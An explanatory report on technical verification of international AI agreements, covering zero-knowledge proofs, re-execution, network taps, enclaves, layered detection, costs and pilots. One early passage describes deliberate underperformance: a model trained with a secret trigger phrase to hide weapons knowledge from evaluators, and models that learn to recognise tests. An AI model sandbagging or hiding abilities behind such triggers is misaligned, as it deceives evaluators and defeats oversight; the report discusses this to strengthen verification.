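Attestation shows that a particular program produced a particular score, but the test itself may still be poor. With 500 prompts, a measured rate of 2.4% toxic answers has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. A model that gave no harmful answers to 500 prompts could still have a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful answers per million similar prompts.

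A model's score also depends on how it is prompted. Llama scored 58.9% in a trial by Schnabl and colleagues, compared with a published 66.7% when each prompt included five worked examples. They attribute the difference to prompting. A Verifier that omitted the examples would underestimate the model by almost eight points. An evaluator would normally notice odd answers and improve the prompts, but it cannot if only the score leaves the enclave. The Verifier can test its prompts on public models beforehand, though the secret model may respond differently.

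A harder problem is deliberate underperformance, which Schnabl and colleagues mention as a known risk in audits. A Prover could train its model to answer weapons questions badly unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. Planting such a phrase might take little work, since the fingerprinting experiments planted theirs with at most 60 training examples. The hash would match the deployed model and the enclave would report the score correctly, but the Prover's own scientists could still use the hidden ability. A model might also learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it.

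Enclaves allow deeper tests than an ordinary interface. Trask, Messing and colleagues list several methods that usually require the weights, including examining a model's internal activations and altering them to change its behaviour. The Verifier could run these inside the enclave without taking the weights away. It could also fine-tune the model there on a few weapons questions with correct answers. A large improvement on different questions would suggest that the model already had the knowledge. However, each method gives the Prover more code to review and produces more results that might leak. All of them could also fail to detect a well-hidden ability.

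## What would verifying a frontier training run cost?

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient case for comparing costs because Meta has published the model's size, the amount of training text (15.6 trillion tokens) and the total training computation (about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP). Suppose training took a million steps on 16,384 H100 chips. At Meta's reported efficiency, the chips would need 68 days of continuous running, so 100 days is a reasonable round figure that allows for interruptions. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites published estimates of $60 million to $120 million for such a run. The calculations below assume $100 million.

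### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run is far from feasible. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimate that proving training takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. On the same chips, a proof of the 100-day run would take 50 million days, or about 137,000 years, and cost $50 trillion. Finishing the proof in 100 days would require 8 billion chips. The proofs of LoRA fine-tuning described earlier took only about 1,000 times as long as ordinary steps, but at that ratio a proof of the whole run would still take 274 years.

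### Repeating a sample on trusted chips

Re-execution needs chips that both sides trust, but no proofs. Repeating the whole run would require a second cluster as large as Meta's, so the Verifier would repeat only randomly chosen segments. The audit described earlier, which has a 95% chance of exposing a record that is 1% false, needs at most 299 checks. Their cost depends on how often the Prover saves the state of the training run.

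That state includes more than the 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A common training method also keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages based on its gradient. These three numbers take up four bytes each, so the state needed to restart training is about 4.9 terabytes.

| Steps between saved states | Share of the run to repeat | Trusted chips needed to keep pace | Storage if the Prover keeps every state |
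|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 26% | 4,200 | 4.9 petabytes |
| 100 | 3% | 480 | 49 petabytes |
| 10 | 0.3% | About 60, the fewest that can hold one state | 490 petabytes |

Frequent saving during training can make storage cost more than repeating part of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues price 81 terabytes at about $50,000 a year. At that rate, 49 petabytes would cost about $30 million a year, compared with about $3 million for repeating 3% of the run.

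The Prover can avoid most of the storage cost if the Verifier chooses its segments every day. The Prover would first commit to that day's saved states, the Verifier would then pick about three segments, and the Prover could delete the rest. With a state saved every 100 steps, one day's states are about 490 terabytes, which would cost $300,000 a year to store at the same rate.

The trusted cluster is harder to provide than the storage, partly because it would have to add numbers in the same order as a cluster 34 times its size. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* nevertheless prefers re-execution on computers cut off from any network, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data that a Prover has designed to fool partial re-execution.

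### Proving only the sampled parts

Zero-knowledge proofs of samples would remove the need for a trusted cluster. The idea is not new. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that prove randomly chosen training steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed a version for frontier models:

1. Before training, the Prover writes a machine-readable specification of one training step. It covers the model's layers, the order of additions, the random seeds and the way the chips share the work. The Prover keeps it secret and publishes a commitment to it, the dataset and the starting weights.
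2. The Verifier picks random items from the committed dataset. The Prover trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the specification.
3. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The Prover publishes the hashes in a chain that fixes their order.
4. A network tap separately hashes the traffic between servers. Without it, the Prover could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
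5. After signing the finished record, the Verifier reveals a random number that it committed to before training. This number determines which steps, layers and matrix entries the Prover must prove.
6. The Prover repeats the selected work on its own chips and proves that the results match the hashes and the specification.

The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a public checking program on secret inputs and proves that they passed. In the earlier matrix example, the row (1, 2) and the column (5, 7) give 19. The Prover would show that the row, the column and the result match the hashes, and the program would recompute 1 × 5 + 2 × 7, rounding at each addition exactly as the chip does. The Verifier learns the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but not the rest of the architecture.

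The program checks the floating-point numbers that the chips used, so there is no need to establish whether a fixed-point copy behaves like the real model. But proving each operation takes a lot of computation, because sumcheck relies on exact arithmetic and the program cannot use it for sums that the chip has rounded. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and addition requires about 90 constraints, the small equations that make up a proof, and that a chip can prove about a million constraints a second. At that rate, a chip can prove about 11,000 multiply-and-add operations a second, compared with the roughly 200 trillion a second it performs during training.

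Proving an operation this way therefore takes almost 20 billion times as long as performing it, a much worse ratio than Baker and colleagues estimated. The design is practical because it proves only a small sample of the operations. Its reported training overhead is five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate, but that estimate was for proving every operation.

### What the projected 2% to 10% covers

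Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that their protocol would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training the 405-billion-parameter model. Only the largest item rests on a measured training run:

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama with eight H100s, then extrapolated |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimate that assumes better software |
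| Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving the opening step | Under 0.01% | Estimate for a small batch |
| Proving samples during the run | About 0.33% | Estimate |

The slowdown from repeatable arithmetic grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. Arun and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown for training, 67% or more, partly because their software makes different types of chip produce the same results. The new measurements leave out a common way of training large models, which splits each matrix between the chips inside a server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that making this repeatable with existing software greatly slows communication and could add 6% to 10% to the time per step. They propose writing new software to avoid the delay.

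The hashing estimate may also be optimistic. A simpler version of the hashing program adds 1.6% to 3.3% overhead. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate results and later repeats samples in trusted hardware, with a reported overhead of 11% to 36%.

The storage estimate covers only the latest 100 steps, which is about 14 minutes of training in a run of a million steps over 100 days. In the main version of the protocol, the Verifier chooses its samples at the end, so the Prover must keep every step's weights or recreate them. Keeping them all would take 810 petabytes and cost about $500 million a year at the paper's storage price. Recreating them from less frequent checkpoints means repeating part of the run. The paper outlines another version in which the Verifier draws samples from each short window before the Prover deletes the data, but the paper's main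 security calculation does not cover that version.

Proving one full step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost about $14,000, assuming the step contains only 2,048 tokens. Meta's main batches contained 16 million tokens. Checking the gradient of a single weight means adding a term for every token, so the paper's cost formula gives more than 200 times as many constraints for a full batch, which would raise the price to about $3 million per step. The Prover could reduce this cost by also committing to partial sums, but that would require more hashing.

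### Does a sample support a claim about the whole run?

A small sample may be enough to check a limit on computation. A Prover could exceed the declared amount by using wider layers, more layers, more steps or more text. Wider layers would give the weight matrices shapes that don't match the specification. Extra layers would produce gradients that don't match the declared model, and extra steps would show up in the network tap's count of messages.

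If the Prover trained on α times as much text as it declared, the chance that Q random checks of the input would expose it is

1 − α^(−Q).

The Verifier needs seven checks for a 99% chance of detecting that a model was trained on twice as much text as declared, and 49 checks if the excess was 10%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all the checks needed to verify compliance with a computation limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

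However, these checks leave a serious gap because the commitment fixes the starting weights without showing that they are untrained. The paper leaves that proof to a later version. A Prover could secretly train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, commit to the result as its starting weights and declare only the rest of the training. Deriving the weights from a public seed, as in the protocol by Choi and colleagues, would close this gap.

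Sampling gives weaker support to the claim that every step followed the specification. The table shows the chance of catching a false record if the Verifier audits complete steps at random and each audit of a false step exposes it. Its costs are based on the $14,000 estimate.

| False steps in a million | 10 steps audited ($140,000) | 1,000 steps audited ($14 million) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 10% | 99.996% |
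| 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The 0.33% in the projected overhead covers checking 10 complete steps and running about 10,600 narrower checks, most of them on a single operation. The narrower checks would almost certainly expose a Prover that falsified everything in 1% of its steps. They would usually miss a change to only one of the roughly 2,600 matrix products in each of those steps, since 10,000 single-operation checks would have about a 4% chance of finding it. The audit of 1,000 complete steps would add more overhead than the rest of the protocol.

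Each proof also samples entries within a matrix. If it samples 4,605 entries, it has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the matrix, and about a 1 in 100 chance of missing one that affects 0.1%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can detect widespread cheating but cannot rule out a single carefully placed false step. Such a step could include 16 million tokens of undeclared text, although the model would probably learn little from seeing it once.

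An honest Prover could also fail the audit. The authors expect 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run of this size, and repeating an affected step would not give the recorded result. With 1,000 such steps in a million, an audit of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of including at least one. If the Prover has to recreate the weights from an earlier checkpoint, a single error also causes mismatches in every later step up to the next checkpoint. The authors know of no reliable way to distinguish such errors from cheating designed to look like them.

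### What the design leaves out

Llama 3.1 405B is a favourable case because it is a dense model and the protocol covers only the pre-training of dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, the choice of weights for each token depends on the data, so the Prover would have to commit to those choices too. In reinforcement learning, the Prover would also have to prove how the model generated its own training data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that mixture-of-experts architectures and reinforcement learning are both increasingly important to frontier models.

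The design does not cover training spread over several data centres, where different organisations may control parts of the network. It also has no independent record of traffic inside a server. The tap between servers has to hash at least 400 gigabits a second, and someone has to work out which bytes on the cable belong to which intermediate result. Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for this.

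Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029, compared with six to ten years for specially designed verification chips. Their estimate depends on coordinated work on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done. The team's first target is a model with a million parameters, and they would have to redesign the protocol if that turned out to be impossible.

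One of them writes in a funding application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), that if the work fails, it will most likely be because the researchers find only secure protocols that cost too much or affordable ones that are open to attack. Xia and colleagues cite the June paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

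### Where proving time goes

Faster hardware helps only if it speeds up the parts that take the most time, and Xia and colleagues found that these parts vary between proof systems. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving that the fixed weights match their commitments takes about 11.5 seconds, however long the text is. Proving the same for the intermediate results takes 6 seconds for a text of 64 tokens and 55 seconds for one of 2,048 tokens.

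In zkLLM, recalculating the model in whole numbers accounts for 44% of the proving time at 2,048 tokens. If a new chip did that part 100 times faster, the whole proof would speed up by a factor of only

1 / (0.56 + 0.44/100) ≈ 1.8.

The same effect appears in Chimera, a published system that made sumcheck about eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster.

Too little memory can prevent a proof from running. In tests by Xia and colleagues, proving a LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model used 56 gigabytes, which is too much for a 40-gigabyte chip. An 80-gigabyte chip completed the proof in 327 seconds. Moving data took at most 8% of the time in the tests where they measured it.

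Xia and colleagues also reviewed 20 hardware accelerators for zero-knowledge proofs. Nine mainly speed up two operations that are central to older proof systems, while provers for large language models rely heavily on sumcheck and table lookups. Only three of the 20 reports include a test on a neural network, and none includes a test on a language model. Existing AI chips may be more useful in the near term. One system that uses their matrix units for proof arithmetic had a reported 36-fold gain over an ordinary GPU prover, though not on an AI model.

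The floating-point protocol would be a clearer target for new hardware because multiplication and addition account for more than 99% of its constraints. Its developers hope to reduce the 90 constraints per operation to between 30 and 50, and think a new mathematical shortcut for rounded sums could cut the main cost by a factor of 10 to 100. If proofs became 100 times cheaper, auditing 1,000 complete steps would cost $140,000 instead of $14 million. Proving the entire run would still be impractical, because even a thousandfold speedup would only reduce Baker and colleagues' estimate from 137,000 years to 137.

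### Who pays?

The Prover bears any cost that arises on its own chips, including slower training, hashing and proofs. A 10% slowdown would also delay a 100-day run by ten days unless the Prover added more chips. But neither state would want the other alone to supply equipment that the Verifier must trust. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme with special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The two states could share the cost of the monitoring hardware and the separate data centre, especially if each expected to inspect the other.

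With enclaves, the Prover would bear most of the cost, but *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current versions as generally unsuitable for training the largest models. Testing the finished model is far cheaper, but it does not show how much computation went into training. The estimate below for proving a test score starts from Liang and colleagues' result for a 13-billion-parameter model and assumes that cost grows in proportion to model size.

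| Technique | Cost for the reference run | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | About $50 trillion | Prover |
| Re-execution of the whole run | About $100 million, using 16,384 trusted chips | Both states, for the trusted cluster |
| Re-execution of 3% of the run | About $3 million of trusted computation | Both states |
| | $1.6 million to $8.2 million for repeatable arithmetic, plus about $300,000 a year for storage | Prover |
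| Floating-point proofs of samples | $2 million to $10 million, or up to $14 million more with 1,000 complete steps | Prover |
| | Network taps, with no price yet | Both states |
| Training inside enclaves | $10 million to $13 million, if the slowdown measured on eight chips held for the whole cluster | Prover |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score on 1,000 questions | About $2,300 | Prover |
| Comparison of the model's loss on 2,000 declared and held-out texts | A few dollars, plus a guarded machine | Both states |

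## How can the techniques be combined?

Every technique in the cost comparison leaves something unchecked, however much the two states spend on it. A zero-knowledge proof covers only the work that the Prover declares. A network tap copies only the traffic on its own cable, so it misses data sent over another cable or carried by hand on a hard drive. An enclave can be trusted only as much as the company that made its chip. A Verifier therefore has to combine techniques so that one catches what another misses, which works only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

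### Six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's task into four questions:

- Did the Prover really do the work it declared?
- Does that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Does the Prover have chips it has not declared?

A Prover that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught. Suppose the checks on declared work and declared chips would expose a violation at least 90% of the time, but the search for undeclared chips would succeed only 20% of the time. A rational Prover would cheat in a hidden data centre, so the whole system would catch it about 20% of the time, however good the other checks were. The Prover could also split a violation between declared and hidden chips so that each part looked too small to matter. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring each check to detect violations half as large.

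They describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle answer all four questions without the others.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign a record of every job | The manufacturer or owner may have tampered with the chips |
| Network taps | The traffic does not fit the declared work | Tapping every link between chips requires redesigned hardware |
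| Sensors and re-execution | Power use, running time or repeated samples do not fit the declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the violation | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking reveal the violation | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

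Taps and sensors cannot monitor a site nobody knows about. Baker and colleagues would add either inspections that track chips from manufacture to destruction or sealed servers that block prohibited work, to cover undeclared chips.

The layers that rely on people need little new technology, and they make the technical layers harder to defeat. Someone who worked in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A state that sabotaged its chips would therefore risk exposure by the people who sabotaged them, as well as by those who ran the prohibited training.

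### When layers fail together

All three technical layers depend on hardware and software that a state could attack. Baker and colleagues expect security features inside AI chips to be the most vulnerable, because manufacturers design these chips for speed and cannot easily repair them after sale. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for enclaves and secure start-up. Separate monitoring devices can be simpler and can come from suppliers the Verifier trusts, but the two sides still have to check how they were made and installed.

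The three layers that rely on people all work less well if only a few carefully chosen employees know about the violation. They will also become less useful if AI systems take over more of the engineers' work.

A shared weakness limits how much extra layers can achieve. Suppose three layers each catch a violation 80% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³ = 0.008, so together they catch it 99.2% of the time. Now suppose all three use the same component, and there is a 15% chance that the Prover knows how to defeat it. If c is that chance, d is each layer's detection rate and n is the number of layers, the chance that every layer misses the violation is

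c + (1 − c) × (1 − d/(1 − c))ⁿ.

With c at 0.15 and d at 0.8, three layers miss the violation 15.02% of the time, even though each layer is as good as before. A fourth layer with the same component would reduce that by less than 0.02 percentage points. A whistleblower programme that worked only 30% of the time but did not use the component would reduce it by 4.5 points. When choosing what to add, a Verifier should therefore care more about how differently a layer could fail from the existing ones than about how well it performs alone.

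### Taps outside, a sealed room inside

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, proposes a combined system in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The two sides could add it to existing data centres, and neither would have to trust the other's chips. The design builds on the taps proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which would be placed on every cable that carries information into or out of a cluster.

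The taps run all the time:

1. A glass splitter copies the light on the cable that carries prompts in and answers out, and sends the copy to the tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets and signs the hashes. Its circuits do only this job, and it does not interpret the content. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information.
3. The Prover's equipment converts the tap's signal from light to electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. A copy of the cleaned signal returns to the tap, so the Verifier can check that the Prover has not changed the hashes.
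4. Both sides store the hashes. The Prover also recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The Prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which states what each stretch of hashes contains.

The Verifier can then audit any part of this record later. *If you can't trust then verify* describes the Verifier making thousands of such requests a day, choosing what to audit from the manifest, at random or in any other way. Each audit has five steps:

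1. The Verifier sends the chosen hashes over a one-way link to a sealed room inside the Prover's data centre.
2. The Prover supplies the traffic behind the hashes, along with the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. Three small clusters in the room receive identical copies. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each trust one of the clusters.
4. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, re-executes the computation and tests the result against the agreed rules.
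5. If all three reach the same verdict, a short message goes to both sides. If they found no problem, it contains only the hashes they checked.

A Prover that cannot produce traffic matching a hash fails the audit. If re-execution gives a different answer or the clusters disagree, the two sides investigate. No verdict is released if the clusters disagree.

Re-execution requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Each cluster therefore pairs such a chip with a small, simple computer. The computer sends the chip the inputs and compares the chip's answer with the one the Prover declared. It never sends the chip the declared answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot pass the check by copying it.

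The two sides have to inspect the splitters, one-way links and enclosures jointly. This is much easier than inspecting a chip, because a simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The Prover's secrets are most at risk in the sealed room, because the Verifier's cluster works there on unencrypted prompts and weights. If rigged, that cluster could leak information by disagreeing with the others. Cankaya notes that each opportunity to disagree can leak one bit, and wants the two sides to agree on a maximum fault rate. Even infrequent faults can leak information through their timing. There are about 2¹¹¹ ways to place ten faults among 10,000 audits, so ten faults could reveal up to 111 bits, enough to convey many design settings.

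Cankaya would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. zkLLM reports 803 seconds per proof, and at that rate 100 chips could prove about 10,800 answers a day. If no proof failed, the Verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of that day's answers were false. The proofs would give the Verifier no information about chips that had not answered any users.

### Can inspectors replace missing technology?

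*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It describes the three as complementary and stresses that the mechanisms differ in maturity. Interviews would fit under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof and network taps under infrastructure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board instead separates human audits, software, hardware and whistleblower protection.

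Both groupings are useful for planning research, but neither shows whether a system has a gap. Two states could adopt one method of each kind and still have no way to find an undeclared data centre. The four questions from Baker and colleagues are a better way to check for gaps.

Human oversight is also the part states could start soonest. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report by Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could begin counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. Chips that report their own location would need better protection first, because a well-resourced state could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location. Inspections are harder politically, though, because they require a closer and more detailed agreement.

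Physical access can replace some immature technology but not all of it. An inspector can see that 500 chips are present and how they are connected, but not what they are calculating. But MIRI points out that large training runs need very fast links between chips, so an agreement could limit those links, and inspectors could look for cables that break the limit.

### One site, two versions of events

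Suppose an operator declares that its data centre is used only to serve one approved model. Amodo says it is building tools to check a similar claim, that a site serves a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. The operator's data centre has 10,000 H100 chips in 40 groups of 250, with a tap on the cable that links each group to the outside. The operator secretly uses two groups, or 5% of the chips, to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. This takes 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 56 days at the efficiency Meta reported. That amount of compute is just under the draft agreement's ceiling but almost 100 times the level at which training requires approval.

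A power meter for the whole site would probably miss the violation, because a chip can draw about as much power in training as in serving users. The Verifier could instead calculate how much chip time the logged answers required, and would find that they account for only 95% of the total. If its daily estimates have a random error of 10%, the error in their 56-day average is about 1.3%, small enough to detect a 5% gap. But averaging does not help if the estimates are wrong by 5% in the same direction every day, for instance because the Verifier has misjudged the efficiency of the operator's software. Separate meters for each group would make the violation easier to see, because two groups would be drawing power with no logged answers to account for it.

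The taps have a better chance of detecting the training, because the training text takes up 16 terabytes at two bytes per token and has to enter the building somehow. If it comes through the tapped cables, the operator has to label it falsely in the manifest, for example as "customer documents". If the falsely labelled data makes up 1% of the logged traffic, the Verifier needs about 300 random audits for a 95% chance of including some of it. If it makes up 0.1%, the Verifier needs about 3,000. Checks on the clusters in the sealed room would then reveal documents that the approved model had never answered, or answers that it could not have produced.

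The two groups also have to exchange gradients as they train. At two bytes per weight, they send 40 gigabytes per step. With 4 million tokens per batch, the run has 2 million steps, so 80 petabytes would cross the taps. On a link of 10 gigabits per second, the exchange alone would take about two years. Exchanging updates only once every 500 steps would cut the traffic to 160 terabytes, still ten times the size of the training text. The operator could avoid the taps by laying a fast private cable between the groups, but inspectors could find it.

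When training ends, the operator might try to send the 40 gigabytes of weights out through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya does not expect defences to block such channels completely, but considers it much more achievable to keep them below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending the weights would take ten years. Someone could also carry them out on a memory card, so the guards at the door matter as much as the taps. If the model stays in the building and is used there, its answers have to pass through the taps, where an audit could show that the approved model did not produce them.

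The Verifier could also order a memory wipe. The operator fills a group's memory with random numbers, and the Verifier demands randomly chosen pieces back within a very short time. A machine that kept something else in memory could not hold all the numbers and would answer late or wrongly. The secret run needs about 240 gigabytes of saved state to continue, so the operator would have to move that state through a tapped cable or lose it. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its built-in drives would take hours. The method is still at an early stage, and the Verifier has to rule out other machines helping the group answer.

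People might also expose the operator. If 20 employees know about the run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 33%. If only five know, the chance is 10%.

| Layer | What it might notice | Evidence | What the operator risks revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | A signed record of training, or a gap in the records | Strong, unless the operator controls the signing keys | Code and data, if the protection fails |
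| Network taps and sealed room | Text, gradients, weights or answers that the approved model cannot explain | Hashes of the suspicious traffic | Sampled prompts and the approved model's weights, inside the room |
| Sensors and re-execution | About 5% of chip time with no declared work | A statistical gap, open to dispute | The site's workload and efficiency |
| Whistleblowers | Someone who knows about the run | Testimony, perhaps with documents | Unrelated secrets that the person discloses |
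| Interviews | Conflicting accounts of the two groups | Grounds for an inspection | Answers that go beyond the agreed questions |
| National intelligence | Messages about the run | A report whose source may have to stay secret | Anything else the rival collects |

The 500 chips fall below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to cover. The researchers think chip features and network taps might still work for small deployments of advanced models, but they doubt that sensors or the layers that rely on people would. In this case, the most useful response to an unexplained hash would be to send inspectors to the two groups of chips before the run ended.

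### False alarms, links between sites and unmonitored chips

Critics of Cankaya's design worry most about false alarms. He suggests that AI agents in the sealed room could judge whether people are using an approved model for prohibited purposes. Suppose the agents screen a million answers a day, of which ten are violations. If they catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, they raise about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than 1% are real. Cankaya proposes measuring the normal alarm rate in advance and agreeing on how to investigate alarms, as with hardware faults. The Verifier can also screen stored traffic again with better software, so a cheat has to evade future programs as well as current ones.

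This reply works well for the site in the example, because re-execution can settle whether the approved model produced an answer. It is much weaker for rules about how people use a model. No procedure can handle a thousand alarms a day if people must examine private conversations to investigate each one.

Traffic between data centres is another difficulty, because if developers may train one model across several sites, data that leaves a monitored site could go to an unmonitored one. The rules could require every hash that leaves one site to match a hash that arrives at another monitored site. For links too fast to record in full, the Verifier could sample cables at random without telling the Prover which ones. Supporters of the design expect future clusters to be large enough that developers will not need to spread pre-training across sites. That may be true of honest developers, but MIRI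 warns that monitoring large data centres gives cheats an incentive to find ways of training across many small ones.

The burden of monitoring could also push work, legitimate or not, onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. That would reduce the incentive to move work to unmonitored chips, but it would not stop a state that had already decided to cheat.

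Cankaya's design does not cover undeclared data centres, so it needs a separate system for tracking chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on such tracking to verify its limits on training. MIRI also recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips and their supply chain is easier to secure. New chips could be registered when they leave the factory. Chips already sold are harder to account for, and someone with 500 missing chips could carry out the secret run in the example at a site with no taps.

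## How close are the techniques to use in an agreement?

No two states have yet used these techniques to check an agreement on AI, and most of the techniques have run only in laboratories. Before rival states could rely on one, it would have to pass through roughly five stages:

1. **Theory:** researchers have a design and an argument that it should work.
2. **Laboratory demonstration:** they have run it, usually on a small model.
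3. **Pilot:** it has run on data-centre hardware with a real model or real users.
4. **Hostile testing:** skilled attackers have tried to fool it and failed.
5. **Acceptance:** both states have agreed to act on its results.

The order is not strict. For example, companies already sell services that run in secure enclaves, although attackers with physical access have extracted signing keys from the chips.

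| Technique | Furthest stage with public evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of frontier training | Theory | Proofs cover small networks and single fine-tuning steps; designers of a sampled version expect a proof of concept in about 36 months |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's answers | Laboratory | One pass through a model with 13 billion parameters |
| Re-execution of training | Laboratory | Checks of false records on a 124-million-parameter model |
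| Re-execution of a model's answers | Laboratory; Amodo is building a pilot | DiFR detected altered versions of a 30-billion-parameter model |
| Network taps | Theory; Amodo is building a pilot | Published designs |
| Power sensors | Laboratory; Lucid Computing plans a pilot | Early work on telling types of computation apart |
| Forensic tests for training data | Laboratory | Weak results for single texts, better ones for whole datasets |
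| Fingerprints in weights | Laboratory | All 69 related pairs found among 21 public models |
| Fingerprints in a model's answers | Laboratory; failed hostile testing | Attackers completely defeated eight of ten schemes |
| Secure enclaves | Pilot; failed hostile testing | Google's trial had real secrets on both sides; *TEE.fail* extracted keys |

Hash functions are much further along. SHA-256 has withstood more than two decades of attack.

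A check on which model is running may be the first technique to advance. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes it as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers want it because it could reveal an insider who had tampered with a model. Anthropic has promised a prototype that ties a model's answers to a particular set of weights. Commercial demand could pay for a pilot, but few customers need protection against a hostile state.

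### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

On a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, Amodo is combining network taps with DiFR, which re-runs logged answers and allows for rounding noise. It is also working on power analysis and memory wipes. The wipes may need a lot more work. According to a participant in an online discussion, an initial Amodo test took about 24 hours to wipe a rack and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The secret training run in the earlier example could survive a wipe that left only 240 gigabytes untouched.

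Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a start-up, will add monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each and check claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded on them. The operator will sign a list of its jobs, and a separate computer will compare the list with power readings, network measurements and attestations from enclaves.

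The institute's security team will then attack the system, and Lucid will not see the test plan in advance. The attacks will include attempts to fake attestations, falsify power readings and tamper with the hardware. Lucid says the results will be published under rules agreed beforehand, even if the attacks succeed. No technique in the table has publicly passed such a test.

Lucid Computing aims to estimate computation from power readings to within 10%. That would be useful, but a consistent 10% error on Meta's largest training run would amount to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost four times the ceiling in the draft agreement. The pilot also has only 16 H100s, about a thousandth as many chips as Meta's cluster. At the efficiency Meta reported, they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The company says that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It expects the hardest parts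 of scaling up to be handling the number of devices and ensuring that each one is installed correctly.

These are the builders' own accounts, and neither pilot appears to have published results yet. Amodo describes Lucid's testbed as already operating, but Lucid presents the project as just starting. If the project began in late 2026, it would finish in the first half of 2028.

Lucid also cites a status report in which Amodo grades the whole field. Amodo finds that the algorithms for re-execution have advanced, but rates the security of the re-execution servers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track". Hostile testing of re-execution has not begun. Researchers have few places to try their own methods. Lucid Computing offers free access to a site in Sunnyvale, California, in its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, but the site has one cabinet and no guarantee of AI chips.

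### Coarse tools soon or precise tools later?

Harack would start with confidential computing because the industry already sells it. Harack thinks companies and AI safety institutes could use the approach from OpenMined's trial at scale today, while a data centre that both sides guard might protect state secrets. Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Neither the US nor China has publicly begun one.

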